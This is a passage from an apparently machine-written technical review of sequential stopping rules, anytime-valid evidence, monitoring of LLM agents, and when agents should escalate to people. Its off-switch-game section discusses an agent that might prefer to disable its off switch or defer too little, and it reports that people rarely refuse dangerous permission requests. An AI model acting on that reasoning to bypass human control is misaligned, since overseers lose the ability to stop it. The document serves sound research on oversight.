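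Bhardwaj also measured how many runs the sequential test needed on four language models doing customer-support, shopping and programming tasks. It stopped after 22 runs on average, compared with 100 for a fixed-length test. But every run passed, so the experiment measures only how quickly the test clears an agent that never fails, not whether it would detect a real decline. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately weakened agents.

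### How many times to ask the same question

Language models often give different answers when they attempt the same problem several times, and the most common answer tends to be more accurate than the first. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) presents a rule that stops sampling once the leading answer is sufficiently likely to be the one the model gives most often overall.

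With only two possible answers, this is Wald's test. If the model gives its more common answer with probability p and the permitted error is δ, the system should stop when one answer leads the other by

ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up. For a 5% error, the required lead is 4 if p is 0.7 and 8 if p is 0.6. Only the lead matters, so a count of 14 to 10 is as convincing as 4 to 0. This is because each vote for one answer exactly cancels a vote for the other.

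The system has to consider every way of matching the answers it has seen to the model's probabilities, and the number of ways grows factorially with the number of possible answers. Huang and colleagues proved that when the required confidence is high, a much simpler calculation is enough, which counts the two most common answers separately and groups all the others together.

In a simulation with eight possible answers, the most common of which had a probability of 0.5, this method needed 12.4 samples at a confidence setting of 95%. An existing adaptive rule that assumes nothing about the probabilities needed 24.6 at the same setting. Much of the difference arises because the existing rule takes more samples than its setting requires. It found the most common answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the new method. When both are set to find it 97.8% of the time, the new method needs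 14.4 samples and the existing rule 16.7, a saving of 14%.

The new method requires knowing how the model's answers are usually distributed, but not which answer is most common. Huang and colleagues estimated the distribution from other questions in the same dataset and tested the method by resampling recorded answers. On a set of common-sense questions, with the confidence set at 95%, it stopped after one sample for both Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini, because these models gave their most common answer at least 95% of the time, averaged over all the questions. For Qwen-2.5-72B, 86.3% of the final answers were correct, compared with 87.2% for the existing rule, which used 5.3 samples.

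The 95% is therefore an average over questions. Even a hard question, on which the model could give either of two answers, gets only one sample. More sampling also can't correct a model whose most common answer is wrong. Even when the existing rule identified Qwen's most common answer every time, 12% of those answers were incorrect.

### Choosing which model to ask

When several models can judge whether a piece of work is correct, the agent has to choose which one to use as well as when to stop. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assumes known rates at which each model approves correct work and rejects incorrect work. The agent adds up the evidence as in Wald's test and can switch to another model after each answer.

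The best model to query depends on whether the evidence so far favors "right" or "wrong". Suppose a lenient model approves 90% of right solutions and rejects 60% of wrong ones, while a strict model approves 60% of right solutions and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If the solution is right, each query adds an average of 0.75 to the sum of log-likelihood ratios with the strict model and 0.55 with the lenient one. The strict model often rejects right solutions, but its approval is strong evidence because it seldom approves wrong ones. If the solution is wrong, the lenient model is more informative, because it seldom rejects right solutions and its rejection is therefore strong evidence. If both models cost the same, the agent should query the strict model while the evidence favors "right" and the lenient model while it favors "wrong".

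Li and colleagues proved that switching between two such specialists is close to optimal when the required confidence is very high, however many models are available. They choose each specialist by its price and delay per unit of evidence, so they may choose a cheap model over a more accurate one. At lower confidence levels, the optimal policy may use every model. Near a boundary, for instance, the best choice may be a model whose next answer could end the test, even if it gives less evidence on average.

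Using only one model can triple the total cost. This happens in an example where two models have the same price, each provides five times as much evidence under one hypothesis as under the other, and the cost of waiting rises in proportion to time.

Fixing all the questions in advance is also wasteful. If each answer gives very little evidence and the permitted error is close to zero, a fixed plan needs four times as many questions as a sequential one. The difference is smaller at ordinary error rates. In the pass/fail example, the fixed test needs about twice as many checks as the sequential test at a 5% error rate, and 2.4 to 2.8 times as many at 0.1%.

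Li and colleagues measured how accurately 18 models judged solutions to university-level mathematics problems, and used these accuracy rates to simulate the two-specialist policy. At high confidence levels, the policy cost only a few per cent more than a benchmark that could use all 18 models. The simulation treated every answer as independent, even when the policy asked the same model about the same solution again. A real model that has missed an error in a proof may well miss it again, so asking a third model could be worthwhile.

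## Do the error rates hold when results are checked after every step?

Wald's test allows results to be checked after every step, because its boundaries account for repeated checks. Most statistical tests assume a single check at the end. An agent that runs one of these tests after every step, and stops as soon as the result favours a particular answer, will be wrong far more often than the test's stated error rate implies.

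### Looking until the result is significant

Suppose an agent has changed a program and is testing whether the change affects its speed. The null hypothesis is that it makes no difference. The agent times both versions and computes a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In an ordinary 5% test, the agent concludes that the change affects speed if the p-value is at most 0.05. If it checks the result only once, after a number of timings fixed in advance, it will wrongly reach that conclusion for 5% of the changes that have no effect on speed.

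If the first test shows no significant improvement, the agent can collect more timings and test again, which gives a useless change another chance to seem significant. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the resulting false-positive rates for equally spaced tests on normally distributed data.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
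| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The rate goes all the way to 100% because new data eventually outweigh the old. By the time the agent has a hundred times as many timings, the original ones make up only 1% of the total, and the new result has a correlation of 0.1 with the old one. The agent then has an almost independent 5% chance of a false positive, and if it never stops testing, it gets infinitely many such chances.

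Statisticians call this practice optional stopping. In one survey cited by *Big little lies*, a compendium of questionable statistical practices, 15.6% of researchers admitted to it. Some stricter stopping rules don't solve the problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated a user who stops only when the p-value is below 0.05 and the sample has reached the size that a sample-size calculator gives for the effect observed so far. With up to 10,000 observations, the false-positive rate was still more than twice the intended 5%.

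If the number of checks is known in advance, a stricter significance level at each check restores the overall error rate. Pocock calculated that the level should be 1.58% for five checks and 1.06% for ten. This requires a larger maximum sample. In an example from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter on clinical trials, a trial with one check needs 168 patients, while a trial with up to ten checks may need 220 to have the same chance of detecting a real effect, though it can also stop much sooner.

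Stopping early also exaggerates the estimated effect, even when the error rate is correct. In the same chapter's simulated trials, with ten looks at the data and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, the average estimate was 0.53 among trials that reached significance and 0.45 across all trials. An agent that stops at the first significant speed-up should expect the true speed-up to be smaller than its estimate.

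An agent that works for days rarely knows how many times it will check its results, so it needs a measure of evidence that stays valid however often it checks.

### Evidence as winnings

Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain such a measure through betting. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each result before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. The gambler can't bet more than the current stake, so the stake never falls below zero. If the null hypothesis is true, the stake is a martingale, like the belief in the uncertain-answer example, because a fair bet leaves it unchanged on average:

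E[Mₜ₊₁ | results so far] = Mₜ

If the gambler becomes rich, either the gambler was lucky or the null hypothesis is false, so the gambler's wealth measures the evidence against it.

In the previous section's example, a check passes with probability 0.8 if the run is on track and 0.5 if it is off track. The null hypothesis is that the run is off track. The gambler can choose a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.6 after a pass and by 0.4 after a fail. In an off-track run, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the bet is fair. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test, and the stake is the product of the ratios from all checks so far.

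An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's stake is an example. The null hypothesis can also cover many cases, such as every pass rate up to one half for off-track runs. The average multiplier is then at most 1, so the product of the multipliers is still an e-process.

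Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often an e-process can mislead. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any error rate α,

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α

To prove it, let the agent stop when the evidence first reaches 1/α or after n checks, whichever comes first. This is a stopping rule, so the expected evidence when the agent stops is at most 1. Let p be the probability that the evidence reaches 1/α within n checks. If it does, the evidence at stopping is at least 1/α, and otherwise it is at least 0, so its expected value is at least p/α. Therefore p/α ≤ 1, so p ≤ α. This is true for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 1/α is also at most α.

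With α at 5%, the evidence for being on track reaches 20 in at most 5% of off-track runs, even if the agent never stops checking. If it used the ordinary test instead, it would eventually get a false positive.

### Why the reason for stopping doesn't matter

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever crossing the threshold, so the error rate still holds whatever made the agent stop, whether it saw the result it hoped for, ran out of money or was interrupted by an overseer. The agent can also continue after a disappointing result, which isn't allowed in an ordinary test.

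An ordinary p-value can depend on plans that were never carried out. Ramdas and Wang describe a data scientist who plans to collect 10,000 observations, looks once after 5,000, continues to the end and reports a p-value of 0.04. A manager asks what would have happened if the halfway result had been overwhelming, and the data scientist admits that the experiment would have stopped there. The p-value is therefore wrong, even though all 10,000 planned observations were collected, because its calculation assumed that the sample size didn't depend on the data. An e-process doesn't depend on whether the experiment would have stopped early.

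A second agent can also build on the first agent's evidence. If the first agent stops with a value of 4 and the second agent's new checks multiply it by 5, the combined value is 20 and the error guarantee still holds. The second agent can look at the first agent's results before deciding whether to continue and which checks to run. Ramdas and Wang call this optional continuation.

The agent must still place each bet before seeing its result, and it must count every result. The guarantee fails if the agent reruns a failed check until it passes and records only the pass. The agent also can't report an earlier peak as its current evidence. If the value reached 12 and then fell to 3, the agent should report 3, because the highest value so far can have an expected value above 1.

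### What it costs to look at any time

Ramdas and Wang compare tests of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. With error rates of 5% in both directions, the best fixed-size test needs 280 tosses and rejects the fair coin if at least 154 land heads. At 154 heads the likelihood ratio is 0.96, so the test can reject the fair coin even when the data slightly favour it. An e-process has to reach 20 to reject the fair coin at the same 5% error rate.

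If the agent checked only once, after 280 tosses, a threshold of 20 would require 162 heads. The false-positive rate would fall to about 0.5%, but the test's power, its chance of detecting a biased coin, would fall from 95% to about 79%. Checking after every toss gives the agent more chances to cross the threshold, so the test's power by toss 280 is about 88%. The agent would need to allow about 390 tosses to regain 95%, though it would usually stop much sooner. With no limit, it would detect every biased coin, after about 153 tosses on average.

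Checking results after every step also makes estimates less precise. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) presents confidence intervals that stay valid during continuous monitoring, for surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical candidates or products. Even when researchers tune the interval in advance to be as narrow as possible at the planned sample size, the paper's formula makes it about 55% wider than an ordinary 95% interval in a large sample. Matching the ordinary width would take about 2.4 times as much data. Researchers who only need to detect an effect can still save data by stopping early. In the paper's simulations with moderate effects and sample sizes, the average saving was often more than a quarter of the planned sample.

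Poorly chosen bets also reduce power, but they don't raise the false-positive rate. Suppose an on-track run passes 65% of its checks, but the agent's bets are designed for a pass rate of 80%. The evidence then tends to shrink instead of growing. To avoid this, the agent can divide its stake equally among bets designed for pass rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The total is still an e-process, and it is always at least a quarter of what the best of the four bets would have earned with the whole stake.

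### Monitoring an agent with learned evidence

In these examples, the agent knew how often checks pass under the null hypothesis. A verifier's scores for a real agent don't come with such probabilities, and each score may depend on the earlier ones. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, a paper first released in 2025, learn the probabilities from past runs. Their null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a false positive is a false alarm. The evidence against success after step t is a density ratio, which is a likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores so far:

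Mₜ = p(scores so far | run fails) / p(scores so far | run succeeds)

They estimate it by using Bayes' rule in reverse. For each step, a simple classifier learns to predict the probability g that a run will succeed, given its scores so far. If π is the share of all runs that succeed, then

Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

For example, if 60% of runs succeed but the scores so far suggest a 30% chance, the ratio is 0.7/0.3 × 0.6/0.4 = 3.5.

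If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and stopping at 1/α would limit the false alarm rate to α. An estimated ratio has no such guarantee, so Sadhuka and colleagues calibrate the threshold on a separate set of past runs. They rank the successful runs by the highest ratio each one reached, then set the threshold at one of these peaks. They choose a peak high enough that the chance of an unlucky sample pushing the true false alarm rate above α is at most δ. For an overall limit of 5%, they set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, which requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the method never stops a run.

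The threshold accounts for repeated checks because it applies to the highest value in the whole run. The guarantee would hold for any score, even a useless one, as long as new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A user who changes the agent or gives it a different kind of task would therefore need to recalibrate. The density ratio affects how many failing runs the method catches, and how early.

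Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, and it stayed within the false alarm limit on all of them. GSM8k, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems, while HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro test question answering. Two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, handled three of the six, with Claude Haiku 3.5 as the verifier. On the other three, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step, and the verifier was a process-reward model, which is trained to score individual reasoning steps. They used 20% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

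The table shows the results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%.

| Method | Failing runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, fixed threshold | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 78% | 31% |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

The second row shows that estimation errors alone can push the false alarm rate above the limit, though only slightly here. The last two rows are harder to compare because the raw score also caused far fewer false alarms. Its false alarm rate was less than a third of the limit, probably because many runs had the same score and no threshold could separate them. Even the best method in the table that stayed within the limit stopped nearly a third of the runs that would have succeeded, which is acceptable only if restarting or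 escalating takes few resources.

E-valuator also stopped failing runs earlier. On MATH with a 30% limit, it took 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. It kept 86% of the original accuracy on MATH with 84% of the tokens, while using the raw score took more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. But an agent that skipped 16% of the problems at random would keep about 84% of its accuracy with about 84% of the tokens, so E-valuator's gain over random skipping is about two percentage points. The gain was larger in the best result on any dataset, which kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

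A calibrated verifier score isn't enough to control false alarms, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose 99% of runs get a score of 0.005 and the other 1% get a score of 0.5, and both scores match the true success rates. A user who wants at most 1% false alarms might stop every run that scores below 0.01. Each stopped run had only a 0.5% chance of success, but there are so many of them that they include about half of the runs that would have succeeded, which makes the false alarm rate about 50%.

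### Is the stopping rule irrelevant?

Many Bayesian statisticians reply that the reason for stopping doesn't matter, because conclusions should rest on the posterior, the belief after the evidence, and the stopping rule doesn't affect it. Suppose an agent stops after 16 passes and 4 fails. The probability of this outcome under each hypothesis is the probability of the results times the probability that the agent would stop after seeing them. Because the agent's decision to stop depends only on the results, the second factor is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The ratio is 47 whether the agent planned 20 checks or stopped because the results looked good. If the agent started with a 50% belief that the run was on track, that belief is now 98%.

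*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* makes this argument for ratios calculated after an experiment. It calls optional stopping "cheating" only when the researcher uses p-values.

In the example, an investigator cannot guarantee a desired answer by collecting data until the posterior favours it, a practice philosophers call reasoning to a foregone conclusion. If the prior belief that a run is on track is 50%, the posterior reaches 95% when the likelihood ratio reaches 19. By Ville's inequality, the probability that an off-track run ever reaches that ratio is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. An onlooker who starts with a different belief but accepts the same pass rates would agree on that limit.

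The protection can fail if the prior isn't a proper probability distribution. A common example is a flat prior, which treats every possible average from minus infinity to plus infinity as equally plausible. With a flat prior and normally distributed data of known spread, the posterior probability that the average is above zero exceeds 97.5% whenever an ordinary test would find a significantly positive result. This is certain to happen eventually even if the true average is exactly zero, so an investigator using this prior can always reach the desired conclusion by continuing to collect data.

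Even with a proper prior, the Bayesian guarantee assumes that the agent's prior and pass rates are correct. If they are, 95% of the runs that the agent gives a 95% chance of being on track will be on track, whatever its stopping rule. If the agent assumes that 50% of runs are on track when only 10% are, a likelihood ratio of 19 will lead it to calculate a 95% chance when the correct figure is 68%. The e-process guarantee doesn't depend on how common on-track runs are, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular run is on track.

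The two approaches can also measure the evidence differently when the null hypothesis covers several cases. A Bayesian averages over the cases, so a false-positive rate that is at most 5% overall could be as high as 50% for a type of failure that makes up a tenth of off-track runs. An e-process must keep the rate at or below 5% for every type. An overseer worried about one rare but serious kind of failure therefore has a reason to prefer the e-process. If the prior comes from a long record of similar runs and all errors matter equally, the posterior is more directly useful. With two fully specified hypotheses, the agent can report the likelihood ratio, which works for both approaches because it is an e-process and readers can combine it with their own prior.

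### Stopping an evaluation when the score is precise

Researchers who test language models usually ask each question a fixed number of times. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a Bayesian alternative from AISI called optstop. It stops testing when the 97% credible interval, the range that has a 97% posterior probability of containing the true score, is narrower than a chosen width. By default, this rule applies both to repeated attempts at a single question and to a model's overall score on a task. If the interval stops shrinking before it reaches the chosen width, a fallback rule allows the test to end.

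Under this rule, a test stops when the estimate is precise enough, not when the result is favourable, so the tester has less opportunity to steer the result. But the interval for a success rate is narrower near 0% and 100%, so a streak of failures can end a test too early. For example, with a chosen width of 5 percentage points and a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, the test would stop after 81 straight failures. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 44% chance of starting with that many failures. Pilditch therefore added a safeguard that requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In this example, stopping on failures alone would then take 416 in a row, which has a 1.5% chance of happening. This matters in tests of dangerous abilities, where even one success can be important.

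Pilditch tested the method in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (right or wrong, a grade on a scale, or a continuous number) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each. Pilditch ran all the attempts and recorded where the rule would have stopped, so the scores for the shortened and full tests came from the same set of answers. The rule would have removed 57% to 97% of the attempts, with an average of 81%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores differed by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. No setting had a success rate below 1%, so this experiment didn't test the safeguard, which Pilditch examined separately.

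Savings were largest for continuous scores, where each answer carries more information than a right or wrong. They also depend on how many attempts the original plan called for, since a fixed test with fewer attempts would save compute too. The smallest saving for right-or-wrong questions was 59%, at a success rate of about 50%, where the test used roughly 800 attempts. A standard calculation for an interval 5 percentage points wide would require about 1,900 at that success rate. The test therefore probably ended under the fallback rule, before the interval had narrowed to the chosen width. A tester who needs that precision would need to check which of the two rules ended the test.

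## When should an agent hand over to a person or a stronger model?

An agent that doubts its answer can escalate instead of delivering the answer or giving up. Whether it should depends on how likely it is to succeed alone, how good the helper is and how much the helper's time costs.

Shaikh derives a rule for an agent partway through a task. Suppose the helper succeeds with probability q, escalating costs a fee g, a wrong final answer costs L, and each further step costs k. The agent has r steps left and believes it will succeed with probability b. Escalating now has an expected cost of g + (1 − q)L, and finishing alone has an expected cost of rk + (1 − b)L. Escalating is cheaper when

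b < q − g/L + rk/L

In the uncertain-answer example, a wrong answer was 30 points worse than a right one, escalating subtracted 5 points, and the helper was right 95% of the time. With no steps left, the agent should escalate if its belief is below 0.95 − 5/30 ≈ 0.78. An agent with a belief of 0.70 should therefore escalate, which matches the earlier calculation. If a wrong answer were only 5 points worse than a right one, the threshold would be below zero and the agent should never escalate.

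### Why the formula escalates too early

The formula compares escalating now with never escalating. It leaves out the option of taking another step and escalating later if the evidence for continuing weakens, which makes continuing look worse than it is.

Shaikh's simulation uses q = 0.9, g = 0.15, L = 1, k = 0.002 and 40 steps. The agent would succeed alone on 60% of tasks, and each step produces one independent signal of whether it will. Suppose the agent's belief is 0.6 with one step left. Escalating now costs 0.25 on average and finishing alone costs 0.402, so the formula favours escalating. If the agent instead takes the last step and then decides, there is a 45% chance that the new signal lifts its belief above 0.75, where answering is cheaper than escalating. It then delivers a wrong answer in 4% of all cases and escalates in the other 55%, so the expected cost is

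0.002 + 0.04 + 0.55 × 0.25 ≈ 0.18

Backward induction applies this comparison to every step, starting from the last. Shaikh proves that the best rule is always to hand over when the agent's estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, provided the signals are independent given whether the agent will succeed. In the simulation, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.08 during the run and then jumps to 0.75 at the last step. Another signal costs so little that the agent should hand over midway only when it is almost certain to fail. If each step cost 0.02 instead, the agent should hand over at the start whatever its estimate, since finishing alone would cost more than the helper.

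The table gives the results for 40,000 simulated tasks. The last column adds the cost of wrong answers.

| Policy | Accuracy | Escalated | Cost of steps and fees | Cost including errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 60.1% | 0% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Always escalate | 90.1% | 100% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Formula above | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Finish first, then decide | 95.9% | not given | 0.140 | 0.181 |
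| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | not given | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Backward induction | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

An agent that follows the formula escalates 62% of tasks after a single signal. It would have solved many of these itself, and the helper fails on a tenth of them. Backward induction avoids this, but it barely beats a constant threshold that Shaikh chose by trying many values. An operator with enough recorded runs might therefore do almost as well by choosing a constant threshold the same way.

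The simulated signals are also unusually good. Backward induction reaches 96% accuracy, the same as an agent that handed over all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96%).

### When the helper fails on the same tasks

The 96% is higher than the helper's own 90% because the simulated helper does as well on the tasks that the agent fails as on the others. Shaikh warns against drawing any conclusions from this result, since tasks that are hard for the agent are usually hard for the helper too.

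That was the case in Shaikh's test with real models. The agent was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and the helper was the 7B version. They were tested on 257 short programming problems. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the problems but only 54 (56%) of the 97 that the smaller one failed. Even perfect escalation, which hands over exactly the problems the smaller model fails, would have solved only 83.3% of the total.

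A single value of q can therefore mislead. The figures imply that the larger model failed on about 4% of the problems that the smaller one solved. Ignoring the cost of steps, escalating is worthwhile when

0.56(1 − b) − 0.04b > g/L

If the fee is 15% of the cost of an error, this gives a threshold of 0.68, close to the 0.66 you would get from overall accuracy. If the fee is half the cost of an error, the threshold is 0.10, while overall accuracy would give 0.31. Overall accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide when the fee is low, but it greatly overstates how useful the helper is when the fee is high.

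Shaikh estimated the small model's belief from the uncertainty of its tokens and had it escalate as soon as the belief fell below a constant threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it escalated 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%. This method reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens than finishing every answer before deciding whether to escalate. It used about as many tokens in total as the small model alone, but would take more computation because each token from the larger model requires more.

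These results confirmed two of the three predictions that Shaikh registered in advance. Escalating midway was cheaper than deciding afterwards, and the belief became better at separating successes from failures as the answer progressed. The third prediction was that the advantage of escalating midway shrinks as beliefs become less calibrated, but Shaikh did not test this on real models. The thresholds from backward induction also remain untested outside the simulation.

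Shaikh estimates the belief first and then calculates the threshold. "Learning to defer" methods instead train a predictor together with the rule that passes cases to an expert. Joint training can help the predictor concentrate on cases that the expert would get wrong. But if the two parts are separate, the operator only needs to recalculate the thresholds when the helper's price changes, and a person can see in a log that the agent gave itself, say, a 22% chance of success.

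### Do language models use sensible thresholds?

*Act or Escalate?* measured when eight language models escalated instead of acting on their own predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt stated how accurate a simple predictor was in similar cases. The model made its own prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Its implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

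The lowest threshold was 53%, for GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-nano's was 91% and Llama 4 Maverick's was 92%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted value was above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was very high. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. The right threshold depends on the costs, which the prompt didn't give, so these differences are not errors in themselves.

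Another test measured the effect of telling models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating. If the helper is always right, the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/4 = 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without this information or lengthy reasoning, 63.9% with the information alone, 61.9% with lengthy reasoning alone, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 87.1% with both. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern in their box-opening game, where a model needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason.

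Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on a type of prediction missing from the training data. But the model learned only to apply the threshold, not to judge its own accuracy. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model usually made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it then chose correctly only 48–68% of the time.

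### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent can be confident that it will carry out an action correctly and still not know whether the person wants it done. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the person but is unsure how much the person values the action.

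Suppose an agent is considering reorganising a team's shared files. There is a 0.8 chance that this is worth 10 to the team and a 0.2 chance that it is worth −30. The person knows which is the case.

| Agent's choice | Team benefits (0.8) | Team loses (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting because the person blocks the harmful cases, which would otherwise reduce the expected value by 0.2 × 30. This assumes that the person never errs and that asking them carries no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, waiting is never worse than the other choices and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out to be good or bad.

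The case for waiting is weaker if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether or not the action is good, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, which beats acting as long as e is below 43%. If the agent is 98% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.2 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.4e, so e must be below 6% for waiting to be better. An agent that is certain the action is good gains nothing from waiting, and loses if the person might wrongly refuse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that if the person is not fully rational, deferring can be optimal only if the agent is uncertain. An overconfident agent would therefore defer too little, even if it aimed to serve the person's interests.

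Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an agent that is too uncertain defers so often that it isn't much use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

Deferring can also fail when the agent knows something that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of an operating system, and the agent knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

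| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person does best by allowing the code only on the new system, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs code for the old version at once and waits only with code for the new version. This uses the person's knowledge to prevent the worst outcome and the agent's knowledge to avoid needless refusals. But in this setup the agent can't explain its request. If it could tell the person which version the code fits, the person could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. An agent that escalates should therefore pass on what it has learned along with the question.

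Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their result assumes the agent can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it had another way to learn this, it might prefer to disable the off switch, find out what the person wants, and then decide. The argument also gives no reason to defer to another agent whose aims differ from the person's.

### Limited human attention

The off-switch game does not count the burden of asking a person to decide. In the file example, waiting is not worthwhile if the interruption sets the team back by more than 6, even if the person never makes a mistake.

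People who get many requests check them less carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers did a coding task in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users.

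These rates would remove most of the benefit of asking in the file example. If the person allowed 86.4% of harmful actions and refused 3% of good ones, waiting would be worth

0.8 × 10 × 0.97 − 0.2 × 30 × 0.864 ≈ 2.6

That is only 0.6 better than acting at once. With a refusal rate of 5% for harmful actions, the advantage would be less than 0.1.

The helper's accuracy q and the fee g therefore depend on how often agents escalate, although the formula treats both as fixed. Each extra request uses up attention that a later, more important one may need. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out that a request is itself a warning if the agent asks only when it sees a risk. If the agent always asks, a person who can't inspect the action learns nothing from the request and must either trust every proposal or block good ones along with bad.

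An automated reviewer can take over some of this work. Anthropic's "auto mode" uses a classifier to review each action, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that agents should ask people fewer but broader questions. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that evaluations of such systems rarely measure the workload they place on people, which makes it hard to estimate g.

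### Asking before it is too late

Stopping to ask can do harm if the agent is halfway through something it can't undo. Suppose an agent is moving a customer database to a new system, with the same payoffs as in the file example. Before the move starts, calling it off is worth 0, and asking is worth 6 more than going ahead. Halfway through, neither system works, and stopping permanently would be worth −40. A person who then learned that the move was a mistake would still let the agent finish, since finishing would be worth −30. The answer can't change the decision, so asking has no value, and waiting for the answer prolongs the outage.

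The agent should therefore ask before the first irreversible step. It can also divide the move into stages, with a working backup at each one, so that stopping remains safe. In the original off-switch game, switching off is always worth 0, so the game doesn't capture this problem. Garber and colleagues let that value vary with the situation.

Asking before every irreversible action may take little of a person's time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million actions by agents built on the company's models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

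Asking late also wastes work, even when the agent can undo it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent gets the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
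|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal after 30% of the run gave only about a quarter of the benefit of knowing it from the start. According to the paper's summary, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the paper's results don't support this. On code-repair tasks with a missing constraint, the success rate was 0.68 when the information came after 90% of the run and 0.56 when it never came. Some groups had very few tasks, so small differences may be due to chance.

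An agent can't always ask at the start, because it may not discover a gap in the task until it starts working. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The best time to ask is often after the agent has explored but before it has built anything on a guess.

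### How often agents ask

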